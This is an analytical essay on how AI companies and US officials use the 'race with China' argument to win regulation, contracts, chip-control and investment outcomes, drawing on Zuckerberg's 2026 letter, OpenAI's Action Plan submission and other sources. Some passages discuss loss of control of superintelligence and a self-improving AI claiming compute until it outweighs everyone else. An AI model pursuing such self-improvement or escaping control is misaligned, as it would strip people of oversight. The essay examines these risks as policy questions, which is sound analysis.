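The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, sued in December 2020 to break up Meta by separating Instagram and WhatsApp from it. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, finding that the FTC had not shown that Meta was still a monopoly, largely because the company now had to compete with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

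Meta won because a Chinese-owned app had already become a strong competitor in America, not because of Zuckerberg's warning that a break-up would strengthen China. The app's success supports his claim that the competition was real, but it undermines the idea that America needed a large Facebook to prevent such competition.

### From social media to AI

Facebook also paid others to make the China argument. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that started in 2020 with Facebook's money, first campaigned against new competition laws. By 2025 it had turned to AI. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, it ran television and Facebook advertisements saying the US was in an AI race with China. Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead".

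Kelly has also argued that Chinese propaganda is meant to turn Americans against data centres, and that politicians who want more regulation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, are falling for it. Even if such a campaign exists, it has little bearing on whether a particular data centre or law is a good idea. People in Louisiana, for example, can worry about their electricity bills without being influenced by Chinese propaganda.

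Meta has two super PACs of its own for state politics. These are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One aims to influence AI policy in California, and the other supports state candidates who share Meta's views.

In July 2024 Zuckerberg used China to defend a different policy, Meta's practice of releasing open-weight models. Critics said this gave American technology to China. Zuckerberg replied in an open letter that keeping models secret would not work, because a model fits on a thumb drive and most technology companies could not stop Chinese spies from stealing one. He argued that secrecy would mostly shut out universities and small American firms, and that the US would do better to lead an open system that the whole world used.

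The argument about spies is weaker than it looks, because a theft takes effort, may fail, and gives the model to one government, whereas publication gives it to everyone on the first day. If security is poor, that is also a reason to improve it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised and the model outdated, but it had no practical way to stop them. The same month, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama.

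The later success of Chinese open-weight models further supported Zuckerberg's point about influence. His letter was mostly about a contest over diffusion, in which an American company helps its country by giving away good models. Many of his critics were worried about a race to superintelligence, in which giving models away helps the follower catch up.

### Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026

Zuckerberg made his fullest statement on AI in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a letter dated 10 August 2026. It mainly proposes giving everyone a "personal superintelligence", an AI agent that pursues its user's goals. A section on American leadership contains much of the race argument. Rendall and colleagues quote the letter, along with statements by Trump and a congressional commission, to show how widely Americans now believe in an AI race.

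Zuckerberg argues that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, because competitors copy AI innovations within months and customers want the best model available. He says any policy that delays American releases "even by a month" could therefore put American leadership at risk. He concludes that falling behind in AI would almost certainly do more lasting damage to national security than any specific problem that arises during its development.

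Zuckerberg gives a commercial reason for valuing a two-month lead. A company with the best model wins customers, and two months of higher sales may be worth billions of dollars. It doesn't follow that those two months matter to national security, particularly if competitors soon copy the work. Delaying a release also need not delay research, since a company can train its next model while the government examines the last one. Zuckerberg could answer that releases provide money and experience for further research, but a month's wait would lose only part of that.

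Zuckerberg does want the government to look for dangers. He proposes that companies share unfinished versions of their models with officials during training, instead of waiting through a fixed review period, and provide engineers to help officials repair weaknesses in important computer systems. This would give officials a head start without delaying the release. The proposal would work best against cyberattacks, because engineers can fix a flaw once they know about it. It would be less useful against a model that helped people make biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a virus. Zuckerberg also accepts that if America's lead grew beyond a few months, taking more time over new risks might be safer.

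In the letter, Zuckerberg cites competition with China as a reason to build power plants and data centres faster, keep export controls on chips, and loosen restrictions on the data American companies may use for training. To show how far America has fallen behind in construction, he writes that countries like China are opening more than a gigawatt of nuclear capacity every other week. That figure is far too high. It would come to at least 26 gigawatts a year, but all of China's nuclear plants, built over more than three decades, had a capacity of roughly 60 gigawatts in 2025. His broader point about energy still holds, because China adds solar capacity much faster than 26 gigawatts a year.

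Unlike Anthropic, Zuckerberg does not want to restrict distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. He defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and says American open-weight models cannot lead without it. He also opposes restricting Americans' access to Chinese open-weight models. Each company's view of how to beat China fits its own business. Anthropic sells access to models that others would like to copy, while Meta wants to release open-weight models and has been trying to catch up.

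Fortune (2026) quotes a response from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter. He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. Zuckerberg and Aguirre both say they want people to stay in charge of AI, but Zuckerberg thinks this means giving everyone a very powerful AI, while Aguirre thinks nobody should build one yet.

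### Facebook as the careless rival

The idea that a responsible company must build powerful AI before an irresponsible one does is older than the rivalry with Meta. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. Google already owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory at the time, whose founders were also worried about the dangers of AI.

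By 2022 some people who worked on AI safety were making a similar case for going easy on OpenAI and DeepMind. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed it in an essay, also released as a recording (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). He imagined oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly community that went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was like this because two of the largest safety teams worked at the two companies doing most to advance AI. He then asked whether safety researchers should be more hostile to such companies.

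Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, summarised the reasons Alexander had collected against trying to slow AI down. One was that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that "the reckless ones will get there first". Another was that a slowdown would mainly affect the US and let other countries go ahead. Grace does not name the reckless companies.

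In March 2023, Scott Alexander guessed at the reasoning behind OpenAI's plans in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published in Astral Codex Ten. He drew on debates he had heard, in which "the good people" who should build AI first were usually the speakers themselves, and "the bad people" they had to beat were "usually some combination of Mark Zuckerberg and China". His account is good evidence that people were making the argument, but it is second-hand and slightly mocking. Alexander did not endorse the argument. When readers began citing his 2022 essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* as an authority, he asked them to stop and said he was not against slowing AI down.

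In the argument he described, the careful companies are two years ahead. If they stop for two years now, the others catch up, and safety researchers gain two extra years to study today's fairly weak models. If they keep going and stop for two years just before AI becomes dangerous, researchers gain the same amount of time with models much closer to the dangerous ones. That time is more useful, so the careful companies should go at full speed now and use their lead later. Aschenbrenner later applied the same reasoning to countries when he wanted the US to "cash in" part of its lead over China.

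Facebook was an obvious choice for the careless company because its leaders had dismissed the danger. In 2017 Zuckerberg said that people who talked about AI doomsday scenarios were being "pretty irresponsible". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that fears of human extinction were preposterous because large language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and engineers could build safe objectives into the more capable systems that came after them.

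LeCun also underestimated how many of his colleagues were worried. In a 2023 exchange reproduced in *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, he said that neither Yoshua Bengio nor Geoffrey Hinton thought AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". The three had shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest award, for their work on neural networks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had just signed the letter asking for a pause. In May 2023 Bengio and Hinton, but not LeCun, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

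A competitor that dismisses the dangers of AI is a problem for anyone who wants to slow its development. Grace argues that people often hold back from valuable technologies, even without a treaty. For example, few have tried to clone humans or alter their genes, although a country that did so might become more competitive. She reasons that nobody has an incentive to build an AI that would probably destroy its builders, but she grants that a developer might be wrong about the danger. Facebook seemed to be such a developer, and warnings that persuaded OpenAI might have had no effect on it.

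### Did the fear of Facebook prove right?

Meta did not take the lead. Its Llama models, released from 2023 onwards, "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026). Falling behind made Meta try harder. It hired a new team of researchers and set up a superintelligence laboratory. This weakens the argument, which someone who favoured racing could make, that racing succeeded because the other companies stayed ahead of Meta.

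The leads that the careful companies won were also short. Alexander wrote that DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead until OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models about as good. In his view, this had "just moved everyone forward together" without putting anyone firmly in front, and had left less time for safety research. The plan to build a lead and use it later for safety fails if the lead is gone by then. It also requires companies that have raced for years to give up profitable products when those products are most impressive.

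Zuckerberg's position on AI risk has changed since 2017. In his 2026 letter, he lists keeping control of superintelligence among the problems Meta must address, and admits that a loss of control could at worst put "humanity in peril". Meta is also giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and check whether each release meets them. Zuckerberg encouraged other companies to do something similar. Someone who dismissed the risk would not go this far, but the arrangement's effect depends on how strict the criteria are and whether the directors ever refuse a release. Zuckerberg controls Meta through his shares, which makes it harder for the directors to resist him.

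His remedy for the danger is a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. Similarly, he argues, many AI agents with different owners would keep each other in check. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares superintelligence to the dragons in the television series *House of the Dragon*, in which the ruling family splits and both sides use their dragons to fight a civil war. The column's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

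The comparison with lawyers works because courts have judges and rules, and both sides usually accept the verdict. Biological weapons are different, since an attacker has to succeed only once. In response, Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials and developing cures faster. He adds that such attacks have been rare, and that if harmful examples begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". If one of those examples is a contagious disease, adjusting after it appears might be too late.

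The balance of power is also hard to maintain if AI can improve itself. Zuckerberg writes that a laboratory will fall behind if it does not let its AI direct a substantial share of its compute towards self-improvement. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes using some compute for self-improvement and keeping the large majority for people's own goals. But at 100 times the efficiency, a system with just over 1 percent of the world's compute would outweigh all the rest. His proposal would therefore protect people only if their agents quickly received the same improvements.

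He also argues that billions of people will use personal agents only if they trust them, so wide adoption would show that companies had solved the problem of making AI serve its users. Facebook's history is a reason to doubt this. Billions of people used it while, according to Haugen, the company knew it was putting profit ahead of their safety. People may also trust an agent because it behaves well every day, without being able to find out what it would do with much more power.

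The people who worried about Facebook had reason to. By their standards, Meta's plans are still risky, and a company that objects to a month's delay is unlikely to stop because a competitor does. But Zuckerberg now makes the same argument about them. He says the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible they thought they were being. He writes that power will go to large institutions if such companies lead, and to individuals if Meta does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta can each give reasons why they should be first, so someone who accepts the argument still has to decide which company should speed up.

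Facebook and China also present different problems, though the argument Alexander described puts them together. Congress can regulate Meta but not Chinese laboratories. If a law required every American developer to test its models or wait before releasing them, a careful company could slow down without losing ground to a careless American one. The companies could then cite only China, and not each other, as a reason to hurry.

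## How the race argument shapes what AI companies do

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic pointed to China's work on "powerful dual-use AI systems", and Google wrote that government policy would decide a "global AI competition". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the three replies as a sign of how thoroughly the industry had adopted the language of national security.

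The race argument can lead employees who think AI is dangerous to see building it as a duty. It makes politicians more willing to grant developers money, contracts and exemptions. A company that once promised to serve humanity can also use the argument to present itself as serving the United States.

### How worry becomes a reason to build

The race argument is most persuasive to the people who would otherwise be most likely to object to building frontier AI. Some of the people who build it think it could do catastrophic harm, which would ordinarily be a reason to stop, or at least to work slowly. But if China will build the same thing anyway, an engineer who resigns prevents nothing and leaves the work to people who may be less careful. The more dangerous the engineer thinks AI is, the more it matters who builds it first.

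Amodei reasoned this way at Davos in January 2026, where he appeared with Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who expected AGI to take longer. According to Stellar Moments, Amodei asked why his company could not slow down to Hassabis's timeline and answered that "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". In the World Economic Forum's transcript, he also says people can address the danger from AI "if we all work together".

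The race argument gives a careful company a reason to keep up in research, but no reason to give its product teams resources that it had promised to its safety team. In 2024 Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* attributes this to commercial pressure. Competition with China and competition for customers are both reasons to move quickly, so an executive can cite China to justify a decision made more to win customers, perhaps without noticing.

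It is hard to know how many employees think like this. Executives give their reasons in speeches, but their staff may stay for the salary, the interesting work or a belief that AI will do good.

### Altman's pitch to intelligence officials

In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that Transformer summarises, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* adds that he made the claim repeatedly and, when officials asked for his source, replied, "I've heard things."

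Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. An official who looked into the matter concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

These accounts all repeat one magazine's reporting, so they don't confirm each other. Still, the case is unusual because people with access to secret intelligence checked a specific claim. If the reporting is right, Altman made a serious allegation to his own government with very little evidence. But he may have believed a rumour, and the official's view of his motive is an opinion. OpenAI later raised billions from private investors, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

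### Contracts and investments

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post*. Scale prepares the data that other companies use to train AI, and also works for the Pentagon. The advertisement read, "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war," and directed readers to a letter from Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. Wang had attended the inauguration, and told Albergotti (*Scale AI CEO to Trump*, 2025) that the new White House was keen to support technology and wanted the industry's advice.

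In Scale AI's letter *Win the AI War*, Wang wrote that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. He also complained that America spent its money badly. By his account, leading companies put about 60 percent of their AI investment into compute, 30 percent into data and 10 percent into algorithms, while the US government put roughly 90 percent into algorithms. He wanted the government to copy the companies' proportions and spend more than China.

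By Wang's figures, the government was spending at most 10 percent of its AI budget on data. His plan would at least triple that share and make the budget much larger, which would benefit his company because it sells data. He also wanted every federal agency to make its data ready for AI by 2027. That April he asked Congress for a "national AI data reserve", and The Japan Times reports that a Republican congressman told him he was becoming a regular there.

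Wang's statement that Chinese models were no longer a year behind was reasonable, because DeepSeek had released R1 the day before the advertisement appeared. His spending figures are harder to assess because the letter gives no source for the tenfold gap, and he had earlier told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the US on AI. The two numbers may measure different things, but he did not explain how he got the larger one.

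Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, says that either America will own AI or its adversaries China and Russia will. Transformer reports that Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while Karp and Wang were urging the government to spend more on military AI, and that Scale won one worth $249 million in 2022. The $10 billion is a ceiling, and the Pentagon can spend less. It is unclear how much the China argument helped win these contracts. Palantir was working for American intelligence agencies long before anyone talked about an AI race with China, and the Pentagon may simply have wanted its software.

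Military contracts matter less to the largest AI developers, which stand to gain more from favourable laws and quick permission to build. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Each ceiling was less than 2 percent of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI.

Investors can also profit from the argument. In a 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to stay ahead of China. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. In 2026 Transformer reported that the fund was said to manage more than $1.5 billion.

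Someone could see Aschenbrenner's fund as a sign that he was promoting a story for profit, or that he believed it enough to invest in it. The investments are good evidence that he expected a boom in AI construction, but much weaker evidence about his view of China, because the shares would rise in such a boom whether or not China was close behind.

### Three of OpenAI's requests

OpenAI's 15-page submission on the AI Action Plan, by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025), mentions China more than 30 times by Transformer's count. It cites China in support of every proposal.

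One of Lehane's proposals would exempt AI companies from state rules on the security of frontier models if they voluntarily shared information about their models with the federal government. He counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. He argued that state laws would give Chinese companies an advantage, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

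Lehane is right about enforcement, and 50 sets of rules would be a nuisance for any company. But a compulsory federal law could replace them just as well as voluntary rules could. At most, the comparison with China supports having a single set of rules, and it doesn't show that those rules should be voluntary.

Lehane also asked the government to protect AI companies' use of copyrighted work for training under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He wrote that if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". He argued that restrictions would hold American companies back without protecting authors much, since Chinese developers would copy their work anyway.

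Although an American court cannot easily stop copying in China, it can make American companies pay for the work they use. Companies that bought licences would spend money but would still have the data unless authors refused to sell. Lehane's argument is therefore stronger against a ban on using copyrighted work than against a duty to pay for it. In the same document, he accuses the Chinese Communist Party of treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw".

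Another request was for special economic zones where companies could build power plants and data centres faster. Projects there might be exempt from the usual federal environmental review, for example through a "national security waiver". Lehane argued that China's government can gather energy, workers and money quickly because it is authoritarian. He added that if America moved slowly, investors would put hundreds of billions of dollars into projects backed by China.

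Competition with China is more relevant to this request than to the other two. Data centres need a lot of electricity, and new transmission lines can take ten years or more. However, Lehane does not separate the time environmental review takes from delays over money and planning, so it is hard to tell how much time a waiver would save. A gas plant would also have the same effect on its neighbours' air whatever China did.

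The administration's final plan promised faster construction and discouraged state regulation, as OpenAI had wanted. Trump's officials already favoured both, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI persuaded them.

### From serving humanity to serving America

When Altman suggested an AI project to Musk in May 2015, he wanted to set it up so that "the tech belongs to the world", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI's 2025 submission begins with a quotation from Trump about America's "global dominance" and ends with the company's mission to ensure that AI "benefits everyone". In it, Lehane proposes sorting countries into three tiers and barring the lowest, China and a few countries aligned with it, from using "democratic AI systems". Excluding China's 1.4 billion people may conflict with the mission of benefiting everyone, though someone could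 argue that the whole world gains if democracies lead.

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how AI companies had shifted over two years from promising benefits for all humanity to warning about a contest between nations. Werner notes that in a *Washington Post* article, Altman used "we" to mean both himself and the United States. In her view, companies talk this way because fear of China is almost the only thing that makes both American parties willing to spend.

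Company policies changed too, and the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* lists several examples. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024. In February 2025 Google gave up a promise not to let its AI be used for weapons or surveillance, which it had made after employees protested its Pentagon work in 2018. Karp told investors that Palantir was devoted to "the service of the West and the United States of America", and that its job was sometimes to scare enemies and "on occasion, kill them".

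Politicians have heard a gentler version of the race argument. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, identifies a theme it calls "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies promote the country's culture, values and interests. At the hearings, Altman connected American values with the freedom of small businesses to use AI. According to the study, however, the largest technology companies tend to buy small AI companies or hire away their founders. In March 2026, TechNet's *Advancing American AI Innovation* (2026), a letter to Trump from several industry associations, described AI developers as "dedicated partners to the federal government".

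Patriotism can also create obligations for AI companies. If a company says its technology will decide the nation's fate, the government may expect a say in how the company uses it. Werner points to the Manhattan Project, in which the government told many physicists to comply or step aside.

### What public documents can show

The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) examines who uses the race argument and what they want from it, and includes a timeline of public documents such as official reports, bills and lobbying papers. It found that the argument had grown from an occasional talking point into an established position, which companies and security officials used to argue against competition and privacy law and for public money for AI.

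In 2021, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google argued in a paper that new competition bills would endanger national security. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making a similar case. *Politico* found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

AI Now also found people who drew the opposite conclusion from the rivalry with China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, warned that concentrating AI in a few large firms threatened American competitiveness. In his 2021 order on competition, President Joe Biden said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

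The more recent study, *When the chips are down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, April 2026), traces how technology companies have used the race with China to seek export controls, military work and lighter regulation. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws largely on the paper, compares companies' statements from 2017 onwards with their contracts, political donations and the government jobs their former staff took.

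According to Liu, the race argument stayed much the same while the policies it supported changed. Biden administration officials restricted China's access to chips because they feared it would reach AGI first. The Trump administration cited the same race as a reason to sell American technology to as much of the world as possible. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

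Documents like these can show who made the argument, to whom, and who gained afterwards, but they are weaker evidence that the argument caused the gain. A company might have won the contract or defeated the bill anyway. A collection of cases in which companies used the argument also can't show how often it works unless it includes the failures. The gains are uneven across the industry. AI Now noted in 2025 that Nvidia and Oracle were losing business because of export controls that the race with China had inspired.

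Documents rarely show whether a speaker believes what he says, and Liu grants that some supporters of the race argument are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The critics have connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Liu discloses this, and names the foundation as a funder of groups that appear to have shaped Biden's policy. A reader has to check the claims in both the study and Wang's letter, since neither funding ties nor business interests are a reason to dismiss them.

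### Are American companies mainly racing each other?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke go further in The Wire China, writing that the race to AGI is "run between U.S. companies, with the spectre of Chinese AGI used as justification". Rendall and colleagues quote another work by Ó hÉigeartaigh, which says that people associated with the US created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. He also co-wrote *When the chips are down*, so these works count as one scholar's case rather than several independent findings.

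The companies' history supports him. OpenAI began as an attempt to beat Google, and researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. China had little to do with either company's founding. The companies also compete mostly with each other for business customers. Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026).

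At Davos that month, the American companies seemed quite focused on one another. After Hassabis commented on OpenAI's plans for advertising, Lehane said he would gladly discuss the subject with "the biggest online advertising platform in the world", meaning Google. Lehane also called remarks by Amodei "elitist" and "undemocratic", according to Sources' *Davos kicks off the AI turf war*.

A company's pace depends mainly on its closest competitor. If every Chinese laboratory closed, OpenAI still could not pause for six months without losing customers to Anthropic and Google. So American companies at the frontier probably influence each other's pace more than China does.

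China has more influence over companies' decisions about open-weight models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves say that the success of Chinese open models had already changed what American companies, including OpenAI, decided to release. Cheap Chinese models also attract American customers, so developers that sell inexpensive AI already face Chinese competition.

Amodei has come close to accepting the point about the frontier. He said at Davos that if the US stopped selling chips to China, the question would become one of "competition between me and Demis [Hassabis]", which he was "very confident that we can work out". But an agreement between the two would not bind OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Binding them all could be done by law, which the companies oppose passing, citing China as a reason.

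### Interest and belief together

Executives who make the race argument may believe it. Werner thinks companies that sell to the military, and their investors, are probably after profit. But in the early writings of Altman and Amodei, she finds a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest and that the great danger is an adversary winning it. The NonZero Newsletter describes Amodei's hostility to China as more ideological and Altman's as more opportunistic.

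A simpler explanation in Altman's case is that he always feared the wrong people would build AI first, and named whichever competitor his listeners worried about. He named Google to Musk in 2015 and China to intelligence officials two years later.

An AI company's arguments can also be both sincere and in its interest without anyone planning it. People who think somebody will soon build AGI are more likely to start a company to build it, and investors prefer founders with conviction. When the company needs something from Washington, its lobbyists can pick whichever of the founder's beliefs is most persuasive there. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works".

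Even sincere people tend to reach conclusions that suit them. Amodei, who opposes selling advanced chips to China, runs a company that buys chips. Lisa Su, whose company AMD sells chips, agreed in September 2025 that the US should restrict its most advanced ones, but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025).

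It is more useful to check whether a company accepts the parts of the argument that go against its interests than to guess at its motives. If China's theft of American AI would be a disaster, for example, the government should probably impose strict security on American laboratories. Lehane did propose security rules for data centres in other countries. But it is odd that he wrote of controls on model weights "if any", and wanted OpenAI's cooperation with federal testing to be voluntary, when he thought the technology would decide whether democracy or autocracy prevailed.

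## How it shapes government spending, chip controls and military programmes

American governments have usually acted on the race argument in the same order. First an official body warns that China is catching up, then people who share its view take government jobs and ask for money, and new rules follow. The rules depend on what those people think the race is about. The Biden and Trump administrations both said they were trying to beat China, but they disagreed about whether to sell it chips.

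### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the 15-member National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman. Other members included the chief executive of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's chief scientist and the head of AI at Google's cloud business.

The commission's final report, in March 2021, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." According to Transformer, it recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making machines. It also called for the Pentagon to work more closely with commercial AI suppliers, several of which had executives on the commission.

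In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. The four were the obvious candidates, and the Pentagon had been trying to buy this kind of cloud system since before the commission first met, so the contract may not be the reward for good advice that it appears to be.

The commission's influence on chip policy is easier to trace, because some of the same people were involved. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that credits much of the work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the White House science office and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. One was Jason Matheny, a commission member who had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Two others, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, became technology advisers in Biden's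 White House. Chhabra later joined Anthropic as its head of national security.

### The 2022 chip controls

When the Commerce Department announced the controls in October 2022, it said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, speed up military planning and abuse human rights. A government could restrict chips for these reasons without believing in AGI, or even in a race. During the Cold War, the US and its allies kept advanced computers from the Soviet Union because they did not want to strengthen its army.

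Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had come closer to the race argument three weeks earlier. He was speaking at an event held by a group Schmidt had founded to continue the commission's work. Sullivan said the US used to think it enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Under this much more demanding goal, almost any sale that helps China is a loss, even a sale of older chips that would be safe if a two-generation lead were enough.

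The idea that AGI would be decisive seems to have spread through the administration after the controls. Transformer reports that once ChatGPT came out, a month after the controls, senior officials became increasingly worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and would give whoever built it first lasting dominance. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's top officials "came back to China", and that the officials had designed every move to stop China from reaching advanced AI first.

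These accounts are good evidence of what the officials believed by the time they left office, but weaker evidence of what they believed in 2022, because departing officials have a reason to describe several years of separate decisions as a single plan. Worry about AGI fits the administration's last major chip rule better. That rule, issued the same month, would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and restricted exports of the most powerful models' weights. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

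### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund AI, cloud and data-centre companies through multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Private companies would have built AGI with public money, whereas the army ran the original Manhattan Project.

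Jacob Helberg, an adviser to Palantir's chief executive, was one of the commissioners who promoted the idea. He later became a senior State Department official under Trump.

The original Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because it suggests that a programme started because of a rival may continue even after the rival turns out to be far behind. The US started the project largely because scientists feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the project continued.

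The commission can only advise Congress. In November 2025 Trump ordered a narrower programme, the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools that use the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. His order also compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to speed up scientific research, which the government has funded since long before the AI rivalry.

### What the Pentagon spends on AI

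The Pentagon's annual request for AI funding more than doubled from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. The 2024 figure was about 0.2 percent of the whole defence request.

For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a category it had not listed separately before, so the figure isn't comparable with earlier ones. About $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft and only about $1.2 billion for software. The war in Ukraine, where cheap drones have destroyed tanks and ships, would have been reason enough to buy more drones even without a race with China.

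Some military AI programmes are also older than the fear of losing to China. Project Maven, which uses AI to pick out objects in drone footage, began in April 2017, three months before China published its AI plan. Its first job was to help analysts in the war against the Islamic State. Replicator, a 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, was openly intended to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and soldiers. It was part of the military contest and had nothing to do with AGI.

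Private investment is far larger than any of these budgets. The International Energy Agency puts capital spending by five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow by another 75 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The government probably affects the pace of frontier AI much more by deciding who may have the chips and how quickly companies can build than by buying AI itself.

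### Two ideas of winning

Most people in the debate over chip controls say they want America to win. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had spent years arguing for looser controls when he told a Senate committee in written testimony in December 2026 that "America must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). A year earlier, Chhabra, who wanted to deny China advanced chips, had asked another Senate committee to keep the American lead as large as possible (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025).

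Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, divides the competition into three parts: building the most powerful models, spreading American AI abroad, and using AI at home, especially in the military. He says the lead in powerful models depends on energy, talent and compute, and that China is well behind only in compute. He therefore calls access to chips and chipmaking machines "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

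He also thinks selling chips to China would make it harder for America to compete abroad. China could fill data centres around the world with American chips, run Chinese AI on them, and switch to its own chips once they were good enough. He says something similar happened with 5G phone networks, where Western technology filled the gaps in China's supply chain until Chinese companies could undercut their competitors.

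This view has supporters in both parties. In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for strong export controls. In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), they predicted that by 2027 AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering.

David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI adviser, defined winning differently. He said it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning everything from chips to finished applications. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips can't easily move it to chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. Every sale by Nvidia also deprives Huawei of money and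 experience it could have used to improve.

The two sides disagree partly about how soon AI will have its largest effects. Suppose a Chinese company buys 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips. Someone who expects AGI within two years will object that the chips will be most useful in the years that matter, and that any harm the sale does to Huawei will come too late. If you expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, you will care less about a short-lived boost to one Chinese company and more about who supplies the world's chips in ten years.

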